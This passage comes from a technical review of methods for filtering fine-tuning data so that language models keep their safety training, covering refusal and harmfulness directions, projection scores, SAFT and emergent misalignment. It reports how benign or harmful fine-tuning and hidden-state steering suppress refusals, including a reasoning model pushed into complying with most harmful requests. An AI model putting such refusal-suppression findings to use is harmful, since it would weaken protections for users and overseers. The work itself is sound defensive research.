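The Refusal-Teacher method changes three things at once, so its overall results cannot be credited to the filter alone. It teaches the customer's task to a base model with no earlier safety training, mixing refusals into the training data. It filters harmful prompts out of the customer's data. It also uses distillation, in which the model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token of a refusal instead of copying one fixed text.

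The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on BeaverTails test prompts after fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on GSM8K problems mixed with different shares of harmful examples. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over the four mixes.

| Method | 0% harmful | 10% | 30% | 50% | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned model, no filter | 2.2% | 16.2% | 57.3% | 71.3% | 39.3% |
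| Aligned model, text filter | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 41.3% |
| Base model and refusals, no teacher | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 7.3% | 46.5% |
| Base model and refusals, with teacher | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 47.0% |

Starting with the base model accounts for most of the gain in accuracy and much of the gain in safety. The teacher makes a clear difference to safety only when at least 30% of the data is harmful.

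Ham and colleagues also tested the filter and distillation separately and together, using their standard mix with 10% harmful examples. With neither, the ASR was 2.0% and accuracy was 47.9%. Distillation alone gave 2.2% and 46.2%, the filter alone gave 0.6% and 46.5%, and both together gave 0.5% and 49.0%. The filter therefore accounts for almost all of the safety that the teacher adds. Used alone, it slightly lowers accuracy, which they attribute to having less data, but accuracy does not drop when distillation is added.

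These differences are small, and the baseline is unstable. The setup without the teacher appears to be the same in two tables, but when half the data is harmful, its ASR is 7.3% in one and 15.7% in the other. The paper doesn't report separate ASRs for the filter and for distillation at that level, where there is the most harmful data to remove.

The second row of the table shows most clearly that removing harmful requests works. With half the data harmful, filtering cut the ASR of an ordinary aligned model from 71.3% to 1.5%. This was a text filter, a version of Llama Guard 3 that Ham and colleagues had fine-tuned on BeaverTails and Alpaca until it was about as accurate as the teacher. Removing the harmful requests evidently matters a great deal here, whether or not activations are used to find them.

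### What a score on the request leaves out

Two examples with the same request always get the same score, even if their responses differ. If one complies with a request for a fraudulent text message and the other refuses it, the filter drops both, although the refusal might have helped keep the model safe.

The opposite error matters more for safety-degrading examples. He and colleagues made harmless Alpaca examples far more damaging by rewriting the answers as lists. The requests stayed the same, so any score computed from them alone would be identical for both versions of the dataset. Lowering the threshold would not help, because it would remove the same examples from both. A filter has to use the response to detect this kind of damage, for instance by measuring how far the response moves the model along the compliance direction.

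Fine-tuning may weaken a model's safety training even after a filter removes most harmful requests. Ham and colleagues applied their fine-tuned Llama Guard to a mix of AlpacaEval instructions and 10% harmful examples, then fine-tuned an aligned model on what was left. The attack success rate (ASR) was 46.5%, compared with less than 4% when the harmless part was maths problems, film reviews or news. If the filter was as accurate as they report, few harmful requests remained, and the general instructions probably caused much of the damage to the model's safety training. The result is hard to interpret, however, because the same mix gave an ASR of only 23.7% without a filter. The unfiltered model also scored less than half as well on the task, so the two runs may have differed in more than their data.

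The full Refusal-Teacher method kept the ASR on this mix to 2.4%. The method also trains on refusals, and without the teacher the ASR was still only 7.3%, so the filter can account for little of the method's effect.

### Perceived harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues were unsure whether their direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger". The difference matters for a filter because models sometimes refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used those mistakes to separate the two signals.

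One study compared activations at the last token of the user's text with those at the last token of the chat template in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2. At the end of the user's text, requests grouped by whether they were harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused them. The difference between the two groups' mean activations gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama-2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

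In a further test, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each request to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, the model normally replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which suggests that the two directions carry different information.

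The end of the user's text therefore looks like the better place for a filter to read activations. A request to "kill the lights" might produce a strong refusal signal just because of its wording, and a filter that used a refusal score would then discard a harmless example. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. Its score has the same two-sided form as LARF's, but it uses the means of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and averages over all layers. Latent Guard correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, compared with 50% to 84.4% for Llama Guard 3. On harmful requests that the models had answered, its accuracy was 93.9% for Llama-2 but only 54.6% for Qwen2. They tested it on incoming requests and did not use it to select training data.

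Despite its name, the Refusal-Teacher may measure perceived harmfulness. Ham and colleagues read the model's activations at the last token of the query. If the query excludes the chat template, this is where Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal for those requests hardly changed. A filter based on this signal might therefore keep working on a model that has already lost some of its safety training. However, because refusals fell while the signal stayed almost the same, the signal is a poor predictor of which examples weaken refusals.

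### One refusal direction or several

Even refusal itself may not be a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for vectors that cause refusals when added and suppress them when removed, while leaving harmless answers alone. They found whole cones of such vectors. A cone here consists of every combination

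$$\lambda_1\mathbf{b}_1+\dots+\lambda_n\mathbf{b}_n,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

of perpendicular vectors **b**₁ to **b**ₙ, leaving out the case where all the weights are zero. A hidden state that lies entirely along **b**₂ has a cosine of 0 with **b**₁, so a filter that uses only **b**₁ would miss it. This could happen to real requests, but the experiment does not show that it does, since the optimisation looked for vectors that change behaviour and not for the places where harmful requests lie. If they do spread out in this way, a subspace score, which covers several directions at once, would be the natural remedy.

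In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used real prompts to compute a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories, ranging from hate speech and help with crime to requests too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for categories unrelated to safety, such as incomplete requests.

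A single direction can therefore be enough to control refusals but may not detect every kind of request that a model refuses. For example, a filter that flags requests whose cosine similarity with one category's direction is above 0.6 would miss a request lying exactly along another category's direction if the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0 would catch it. The problem is smaller for harmful content alone, because the safety categories in Joad and colleagues' data cluster together. The Refusal-Teacher also reduces the problem by training the activations of harmful prompts towards one direction, although its lower F1 on JailbreakBench suggests that this does not fully carry over to new prompts.

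The direction also depends on which prompts go into the averages. Some researchers group prompts by whether the model refused them instead of by their content. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts refused with non-refused BeaverTails prompts, which on Zhao and colleagues' account could give a different vector. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built one direction from each of seven safety datasets and measured how often each direction could switch Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between refusing and complying. The success rate was 96.0% with the best dataset and 66.7% with the worst. The experiment tested control rather than detection, but a filter's operator must also choose reference prompts. An alternative to averaging is a linear probe, which learns the direction that best separates labelled examples and is often more precise than a difference in means,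 according to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026).

Models that reason in writing before they answer raise a different difficulty, because whether they refuse may not be determined until the reasoning is under way. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. When they pushed its hidden states away from refusal, it complied with 39% of the requests if they kept its original reasoning, 70% if they deleted the reasoning, and 94% if it wrote new reasoning under the same push. When they pasted this new reasoning into the unmodified model, it complied with 48%.

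Yang and colleagues' result makes the end of the request a less reliable place to read whether a reasoning model will refuse. It does not rule out detecting harmful requests in these models, since they changed hidden states and did not use them to classify anything. To predict refusal more reliably, a filter would have to let the model write out its reasoning for every example, which would take far more compute than a single pass. Fine-tuning data for these models may also include written reasoning as part of the response. If pasting in reasoning that leads towards compliance can halve a model's refusals, training on such reasoning could plausibly weaken them too, and a score taken from the request would miss this.

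## How far an example moves the model from its own answer

A score based only on the request doesn't reflect what the model would learn from the response. Scoring the response instead doesn't account for how close it is to what the model would have written anyway, and training on a close match should change the model little. Two methods therefore subtract the hidden states of the model's own answer to the same request from those of the training response, and score the example by how far the difference extends along a chosen direction.

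### Trait vectors and the projection difference

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a score for character traits such as sycophancy and malice. Each trait has its own direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a direction. For the trait "evil", the model answers the same questions under two prompts, one telling it to harm and manipulate people and the other telling it to be harmless. An evil answer to a question about a neighbour's lost wallet might be to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.

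Twenty questions and five phrasings of the instruction give 100 answers per trait. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only the answers that pass on both. For each answer they keep, they average the hidden states at one layer over its tokens. The trait vector **v** is the mean of these averages for the evil answers minus the mean for the harmless ones.

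Now take a training example with request *x* and response *y*, and let *y′* be the model's own answer to *x*. With **a** for the average hidden state over a response, the projection difference is

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\big[\mathbf{a}(x,y)-\mathbf{a}(x,y')\big]$$

A positive value means the training response lies further along the trait direction than the model's own answer, so training on it should strengthen the trait.

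The operator computes **v** before fine-tuning, so the score is useful only if the direction keeps its meaning as the weights change. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that trait vectors do keep their meaning. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, they formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector at the end of pretraining. A short round of fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to make such a direction meaningless, but these findings don't show whether the score predicts how far training will move the model along it.

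### From a training step to a displacement

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive the projection difference as a rough approximation to the effect of training. In outline, let **J**(*x*) be the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state for text *x* with respect to the weights, and let **g** be the gradient of the loss on training example *z* with respect to that example's hidden state. A training step on *z* with learning rate η changes the weights by −η**J**(*z*)ᵀ**g**. The projection of a test prompt's hidden state onto **v** then changes by about

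$$-\eta\,\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{J}(x_{\text{test}})\,\mathbf{J}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{g}$$

The first simplification replaces the product of the two **J** matrices with the identity matrix, which leaves −η **v** · **g**. This assumes that the weight update moves the hidden state of the test prompt exactly as it moves that of the training example. The second simplification replaces −**g**, the direction in which training pushes the hidden state, with the difference between the hidden states of the training response and the model's own answer. (Kowal and colleagues start from influence functions, a standard way of estimating how one training example affects a model. These also correct for the curvature of the loss, and the derivation drops that correction too.)

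Both simplifications are approximate. The gradient depends on the model's prediction error at each token of the training response, while the projection difference compares two finished texts that may share few tokens. The derivation makes the score plausible, but experiments are needed to show how accurate it is.

### Tests on bad advice and on real conversations

Kowal and colleagues tested the score on four datasets, which contain biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. Training on such narrow data can make a model broadly malicious or sycophantic. Half the examples in each dataset were sound. The researchers ranked the examples by score, removed some from the top or bottom of the ranking, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B on the rest. A language model then graded the fine-tuned model from 0 to 100 on each trait.

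They compared the projection difference with influence functions, with their own gradient method, and with a raw projection, **v** · **a**(*x*, *y*), which leaves out the model's own answer. In every setting, removing the highest-scored examples substantially weakened the trait. Training on only the top-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more malicious than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, training on the whole dataset gave an evil score of about 1, and training on a selected subset gave a score roughly ten times as high.

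The two projection scores did better than influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions for the evil trait. They did worse on the wrong arithmetic, where the raw projection sometimes found none of the harmful examples. The projection difference did better than the raw projection there but was less reliable than the gradient methods. It was also the best of the four methods for sycophancy in Qwen2.5 on the opinions and medical datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so only the difference could identify the examples that would make it more sycophantic.

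On real conversations, the subtraction did not help. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part of OASST1, a collection of assistant conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all of the data raised the model's score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to about 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data ranked safest by the raw projection gave the best result, with the same ability score and an evil score of 0.8. The projection difference performed comparably.

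These evil scores are all close to the bottom of a 100-point scale, so it is hard to tell the methods apart. The starting model was also a base model with no training as an assistant, so its own answers may have been a poor baseline to subtract. That would put the projection difference at a disadvantage it would not have with an aligned model.

### The compliance-shift filter

A model can help with fraud politely and without any sign of malice, so a filter that protects refusals needs a direction closer to refusal itself. The experiments in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) applied trait vectors during fine-tuning to keep a model from acquiring the trait, and the results suggest that these vectors are still partly entangled with refusal. The steering mostly improved safety as a side effect, but a result for sycophancy in Llama was an exception.

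The compliance-shift filter of Zhang and colleagues uses the compliance direction. They took 100 harmful requests from the data that Qi and colleagues had used to break safety training, and paired each request *x*<sub>i</sub> with a harmful answer and a refusal. Writing **h** for the hidden state averaged over the response tokens, the direction is

$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\mathbf{h}(x_i,y_i^{\text{harmful}})-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\mathbf{h}(x_i,y_i^{\text{refusal}})$$

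They compute it at a single layer, which an automatic score selects, and scale it to length 1, written **v̂**. The score of a candidate with request *x*, training response *y* and own answer *y′* is then

$$\text{shift}(x)=\big[\mathbf{h}(x,y)-\mathbf{h}(x,y')\big]\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

This is the projection difference, computed for compliance instead of a character trait. LARF's two-sided score also projects onto a direction from refusals to harmful answers, but it uses the activations at only one token, disregards the length of the candidate's vector, and does not compare the candidate with the model's own answer.

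A small case shows what that comparison changes. Let the compliance direction be (1, 0), so that only the first coordinate counts.

| | Training response | Model's own answer | Raw projection | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example A | (3, 1) | (2.5, 2) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Example B | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Example A might pair a request for party ideas with an enthusiastic answer, when the model's own answer would be nearly as enthusiastic. Example B might pair a request the model would normally refuse with a helpful but restrained answer. The raw projection ranks A as riskier, but the shift ranks B as riskier because training on B requires a much larger change in behaviour, even though its response is less compliant.

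Some of the Dolly examples that the filter ranked highest fit this account. One asks for the model's views on parenting and has a long, personal answer. An aligned model might well begin by saying that it has no children. Another asks how to trick one's mother into believing one is too sick for school, and the answer explains how to fake a fever with a light bulb. A model might refuse that request, which is arguably not harmless. A third asks for quick ways to lose all one's money. Its answer opens with stray sentences about an executive order, apparently from another task, so the example's high score may partly reflect an error in the data.

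Across all three models that Zhang and colleagues tested, brainstorming and open questions were much more common among the 1,000 highest-scored Dolly examples, while classification and extracting information from a given text dominated the lowest-scored ones. The lowest-scored examples include a question about whether cats have wings and another about a biologist's research, which can be answered from a paragraph the user supplies. The highest-scored responses were also much longer, as they were for LARF. A raw projection onto the same direction might have ranked the examples similarly, because it could also partly reflect length.

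### Replacing the model's own answer with one token

In practice, Zhang and colleagues approximate **h**(*x*, *y′*) by the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, because they think generating the model's own answers would take too much compute. The model computes this hidden state anyway while processing the example. The score becomes the projection of the training response minus the projection of that state.

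The raw projection is faster to compute than the projection difference, but a provider could probably still use the exact projection difference. Kowal and colleagues needed 57 seconds to compute the raw projection for 1,000 examples and 142 seconds for the projection difference, with most of the extra time spent generating answers. At that rate, the projection difference would take about 24 minutes for 10,000 examples. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting some compute-intensive preparation. Zhang and colleagues report half an hour for 10,000 Alpaca examples with their shortcut, against ten minutes for LARF, though the hardware and response lengths may differ between the two papers.

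The last prompt token may be able to stand in for the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's decision to refuse depends heavily on the template tokens that follow the user's text. When they removed these tokens, the share of harmful AdvBench requests that the model refused fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B, from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2, and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2. The hidden state at the end of the template should therefore carry much information about whether the model will refuse. "The last token of the prompt" could also mean the end of the user's own text, but that would be a worse choice because Zhao and colleagues found that the hidden state there mainly encodes harmfulness.

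Even at the right position, the projection at one token before the answer is a different measurement from the average over the answer. A constant gap between the two would do no harm, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The shortcut fails if the projection at the last prompt token varies much less between requests than the projection of the model's own answers. Suppose the last prompt tokens of A and B in the example above have projections of 0.8 and 0.5, where the model's own answers had 2.5 and 0. The shifts become 2.2 and 1.5, so the shortcut ranks A as riskier, just as the raw projection does, and the comparison with the model's own answer no longer changes the ranking.

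One could measure how often this happens by scoring the same dataset with generated answers and with the shortcut, then comparing the rankings. Zhang and colleagues instead report a correlation, which doesn't show how often it happens.

### The correlation with compliance

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation above 0.9 between a dataset's average shift, computed with the shortcut, and the average compliance of its responses. They took 100 examples from the dataset that supplied the reference pairs and 200 from each of six others. Some of the datasets contain harmful requests, others contain harmless ones, and one, XSTest, contains requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. Each request came with responses that either accepted or refused it. GPT-4 graded every response from 0 to 100 for how fully it followed the user's instructions. The correlation held for Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and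 Qwen2.5, with *p* < 0.001.

The correlation therefore rests on seven pairs of averages, or fourteen if acceptances and refusals count separately. Averages can line up perfectly while the score is useless within each dataset. Take three datasets with two examples each:

| Dataset | First example (shift, grade) | Second example (shift, grade) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, 20) | (2, 0) | (1, 10) |
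| 2 | (2, 60) | (4, 40) | (3, 50) |
| 3 | (4, 100) | (6, 80) | (5, 90) |

The three averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is exactly 1. But within every dataset, the example with the larger shift has the lower grade. A filter usually ranks examples from a single dataset, so it depends on the relationship within that dataset, which the averages don't show.

The choice of responses makes the test even easier. For Alpaca and Dolly, Zhang and colleagues replaced the real responses with stock phrases, such as "Absolutely! I'd be delighted" for acceptance and "I cannot comply with that" for refusal. Almost any score that reacts to refusals would separate these. In actual use, the filter has to rank thousands of real Alpaca and Dolly responses, nearly all of which comply, and the correlation includes none of them. Another of the seven datasets supplied the reference pairs, so the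 direction should separate its answers and refusals almost by construction.

GPT-4 also graded how the responses read, not how training on them affects a model. The correlation is good evidence that the shift can distinguish acceptance from refusal across varied requests. The selection test is much stronger evidence about whether the shift predicts damage.

### What benign fine-tuning changes inside the model

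Zhang and colleagues chose the compliance direction because of what they observed in a fine-tuned model. They wanted to know whether benign fine-tuning makes a model stop detecting which requests are harmful, or makes it comply with requests it still detects as harmful. Filtering by compliance makes sense mainly in the second case.

They computed a second direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for perceived harmfulness, from activations at the last token of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They subtracted the harmful mean from the harmless one, so a prompt with a higher projection is more like the harmless prompts. In the middle layers, this direction was nearly at right angles to the compliance direction. They also paired both sets of prompts with acceptances and refusals. The compliance direction separated acceptances from refusals for harmless prompts too, even though its reference pairs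 contain only harmful requests, so it does not just detect harmful content.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the requests from DirectHarm4 through the model before and after benign fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the projection onto the compliance direction was considerably higher from the middle layers onwards, while the projection onto the harmfulness direction moved only slightly towards the harmless side. When they plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups before and after fine-tuning. They conclude that the model can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that it became less safe because it was more inclined to comply.

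The same pattern appears in next-token probabilities. On the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, models trained on low-scored examples stayed close to the original model, while those trained on high-scored examples diverged from it, most of all in the first few tokens of the answer, where a refusal would normally begin.

The conclusion is plausible, but it is worded more strongly than the evidence supports. The analysis of hidden states covers only one model. Separation in a plot shows that the information is still present, but it doesn't show that the model uses it as before, and the small drift towards the harmless side could matter if the decision to refuse is sensitive to it. The sizes of the two movements are also hard to compare, because the same distance may affect behaviour more along one direction than along the other. The analysis also includes no interventions. A more direct test would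 push the fine-tuned model back along the compliance direction and see whether its refusals return.

Zhao and colleagues found that training on harmful answers leaves the harmfulness signal almost unchanged, which gives some independent support from other data and more models. In a pruning experiment in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), fine-tuning on Dolly gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a harmfulness score of 0.300 on HEx-PHI, on a scale from 0 to 1. When selected weights were removed first, the same fine-tuning gave a score of only 0.036. This suggests that Dolly mostly releases an existing ability to produce harmful answers, as a rise in compliance would. Pruning reduced the score less in larger models, by 59% for Qwen2.5-14B and 32% for Qwen2.5-32B.

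Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in compliance to the cumulative effect of all the training examples, which would explain why removing the top fifth of Dolly left most of the damage in place.

### The same data under different training methods

A score computed before training gives each example the same number whatever training method follows, but the method can greatly change the example's effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, both with LoRA and by training all the weights, using the same data and starting weights. LoRA moved the hidden states along a direction for a misaligned persona. The movement aligned less with that direction as they increased the size of LoRA's added matrices, and it pointed slightly or strongly the other way when they trained all the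 weights.

The firm result is that the cosine similarity changed sign, so no projection onto that direction computed in advance from the data alone could have been right for both runs.

Steering experiments have had similarly surprising results. In one described in the same paper, researchers pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction while training all its weights on bad medical advice. Broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, whereas a random push of the same size lowered it. They ran each condition only once, so the figures are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' tests of the compliance-shift filter and Kowal and colleagues' tests on the four trait datasets all use LoRA, so they don't show how well a displacement score would work if a provider trains all the weights.

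## Outliers and distance from safe data

LARF, the Refusal-Teacher and the compliance-shift filter all start from a collection of harmful requests. An operator wouldn't need one if risky examples were outliers in the data. Several papers explore this idea, but they measure distance from different things.

Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning (SAFT), a filter by Choi and colleagues, measures how far an example is from the centre of its dataset. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) measures how close a fine-tuning dataset is to the data used to train the model to refuse. The projection difference and the compliance-shift filter measure how far a response is from what the aligned model would have written. An example can be far by one of these measures and close by another. For instance, a recipe in a file of tax questions is far from the centre of the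 file, but the model might have written almost the same recipe.

### How SAFT finds outliers

SAFT is designed to detect explicitly harmful examples mixed into an otherwise ordinary file, such as a collection of social media conversations. The operator runs each example through the model and takes one hidden state **z**<sub>i</sub> at the start of the response, because Choi and colleagues found that harmful and benign examples were better separated there than at the end. This state reflects the request but almost none of the answer, so SAFT mostly scores requests, as the Refusal-Teacher does.

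The operator then subtracts the average hidden state from each **z**<sub>i</sub>, which moves the centre of the dataset to zero. The next step is to find the top singular vector, the direction of length 1 along which the centred hidden states spread out most:

$$\mathbf{v}_1=\arg\max_{\|\mathbf{v}\|=1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mathbf{z}_i\cdot\mathbf{v})^2$$

An example's score is its squared projection onto this direction:

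$$s_i=(\mathbf{z}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_1)^2$$

Squaring is necessary because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. The calculation doesn't determine which end of the direction is harmful, so the score counts both ends equally.

None of these steps uses labels. Choi and colleagues use 100 labelled examples to choose a threshold from 100 evenly spaced values across the range of scores, and drop every example that scores above it. The score can also be an average of squared projections onto several perpendicular singular vectors, and they use the same labelled examples to choose how many.

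Harmful examples might score highly because they are a minority. Suppose a file has seven benign examples and three harmful ones, and their hidden states vary only along one line, with the benign examples at 0 and the harmful ones at 10. The average is 3, so after centring, the benign examples are at −3 and the harmful ones at 7. Squaring these gives scores of 9 and 49. The harmful examples score higher because the average lies closer to the benign majority. With five of each, every example would score 25 and the filter could not separate the two groups. With seven harmful examples and three benign ones, the benign ones would score higher.

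In general, let λ be the share of harmful examples and **d** the difference between the average harmful and average benign hidden state. After centring, the harmful average is at (1 − λ)**d** and the benign average at −λ**d**. The difference between the groups then contributes

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\|\mathbf{d}\|^2$$

to the variance of the dataset. When λ is 30%, this is 0.21‖**d**‖², and when λ is 1%, it is only about 0.01‖**d**‖². Rare harmful examples lie further from the centre, but they also have less influence on which direction SAFT finds. The method therefore depends on an assumption that becomes harder to satisfy as harmful examples become rarer, namely that the difference between harmful and benign examples is the main way in which the dataset varies.

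### When topic outweighs harm

Many datasets vary more by topic than by harmfulness. Take a file with 20 programming questions and 80 requests for everyday advice, in which a tenth of each group is harmful. Let the first coordinate of the centred hidden states reflect topic and the second reflect harm:

| Examples | Number | Centred hidden state | SAFT score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming, benign | 18 | (8, −0.3) | 64 |
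| Programming, harmful | 2 | (8, 2.7) | 64 |
| Advice, benign | 72 | (−2, −0.3) | 4 |
| Advice, harmful | 8 | (−2, 2.7) | 4 |

The variance is 16 along the first coordinate and 0.81 along the second, so the top singular vector is (1, 0) and the score depends only on topic. Dropping the fifth of examples with the highest scores removes every programming question and two of the ten harmful examples, the same number random removal would catch on average. The score does not use the second coordinate, which perfectly separates harmful examples from benign ones.

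Request length could dominate in the same way, for instance in a file that mixes one-line questions with requests to summarise a pasted article. Response length is less of a concern for SAFT, because SAFT reads the hidden state before the model has processed the response.

The 100 labelled examples offer some protection if the top singular vector reflects topic, because the scores of the harmful and benign examples should then overlap almost completely, and the operator can see that the filter has failed. But an operator with labelled examples could also subtract the benign average from the harmful one and use that direction instead. Choi and colleagues do not compare the two directions, so their results do not show whether the unlabelled one has any advantage.

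### SAFT's results on BeaverTails

The evidence for SAFT is early and comes from two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. Choi and colleagues built datasets of 3,000 BeaverTails question-answer pairs, 10% to 30% of them harmful, and fine-tuned the models with LoRA. They compared SAFT with random removal of the same number of examples, and with a text filter that prompts the language model to classify each example as harmful or harmless to use for fine-tuning. The table gives the share of Llama-2's answers that a moderation model classified as harmful, averaged over three runs.

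| Share of harmful examples | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 35.2% | 37.3% | 39.4% | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Prompted text filter | 35.2% | 34.9% | 37.9% | 40.6% | 40.5% |
| Random removal | 32.8% | 35.1% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 37.5% |
| SAFT | 27.6% | 27.8% | 29.1% | 28.8% | 29.6% |

SAFT did best at every level. With 25% harmful data, it lowered the share of harmful answers by 11.1 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for random removal. Choi and colleagues describe this as a 27.8% reduction relative to the unfiltered figure. They report that SAFT also reduced harmful answers for Vicuna. The prompted text filter was unusable there because it rejected most of the data.

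Helpfulness hardly changed, but the test may not be sensitive enough to show a loss. It measures how closely the model's answers to benign questions resemble reference answers. On one of the two similarity measures, Llama-2's scores ranged only from 0.498 to 0.526 across all the methods and mixes in the table.

SAFT's advantage was smaller on a different dataset. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,000 dialogues from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with an unknown share of harmful examples, and still used BeaverTails to set the threshold and test the model. Harmful answers fell from 18.7% without a filter to 14.8% with SAFT, but removing examples at random lowered them to 16.3%, so more than half of the reduction came from removing data of any kind.

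SAFT is a weak detector of harmful examples. Its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random benign one, was 0.687 on the file with 30% harmful data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Using more directions lowered the AUROC, to 0.599 with eight. This fits the idea that only one or two directions in this dataset are closely related to harm, while the others reflect other kinds of variation.

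With a single direction, SAFT caught 58.9% of the harmful examples, and 54.0% of the examples it flagged were harmful. At those rates, it would remove 530 harmful and 452 benign examples from a file with 900 harmful and 2,100 benign ones. The remaining 2,018 examples would include 370 harmful ones, about 18%.

A lower share of harmful data cannot by itself explain the improvement in safety. Fine-tuning on unfiltered data with 20% harmful examples led to 39.4% harmful answers, compared with 29.6% after SAFT had reduced the harmful share to a similar level. It must therefore matter more which examples SAFT removed than how many of them were labeled harmful.

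### Why SAFT can beat the true labels

SAFT also did slightly better than perfect detection. When 30% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, 29.6% of the model's answers were harmful with SAFT, compared with 32.0% with perfect detection. Choi and colleagues attribute this to SAFT also removing some examples that are labelled benign but degrade safety.

The contents of BeaverTails make this plausible. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan and colleagues tried to protect a model by adding examples labelled safe to its fine-tuning data. Adding more examples from a dataset of explicit refusals made the model steadily safer, but adding more from BeaverTails sometimes made it slightly less safe, which they attribute to the neutral tone of many of its answers. In one BeaverTails example labelled safe, a user asks for the best way to take candy from a child, and the answer suggests offering a deal so that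 the child doesn't feel robbed. Filtering by label would keep this example. SAFT scores the request, so it might drop the example because the request resembles harmful ones.

The size of the training set is unlikely to explain the difference, since removal by label leaves 2,100 examples and the detection rates above imply that SAFT leaves about 2,018. Chance is harder to rule out, because the difference is only 2.4 points, SAFT's result has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and Choi and colleagues give no standard deviation for removal by label.

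A direct test would start with the 2,100 benign examples and remove those that SAFT flags. If this made the model safer than removing the same number at random, the flagged examples would be the cause of the difference. Choi and colleagues did not run this test. Zhang and colleagues later tested the effect of removing examples labelled benign, using Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, but their filters use harmful reference examples.

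### Closeness to the safety-training data

Fine-tuning data may be risky when it closely resembles the model's safety-training data, as well as when it is an outlier. Hsiung and colleagues found that fine-tuning on datasets whose representations were highly similar to those of the safety-training data made models substantially easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests), even when the fine-tuning data was entirely benign. Models fine-tuned on low-similarity data were safer, and this benefit added to that of existing defences. They suggest that users consider similarity when choosing which aligned model to fine-tune.

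The gradient calculation for the model's last weight matrix suggests a possible reason. When two examples have similar hidden states, training on one has a larger effect on the other, but the similarity does not determine whether that effect is good or bad. Safety-training data typically pairs harmful requests with refusals. If a new dataset pairs similar requests with compliant answers, training on it could make the model much less likely to refuse. Training on a dataset of knitting patterns would affect refusals less.

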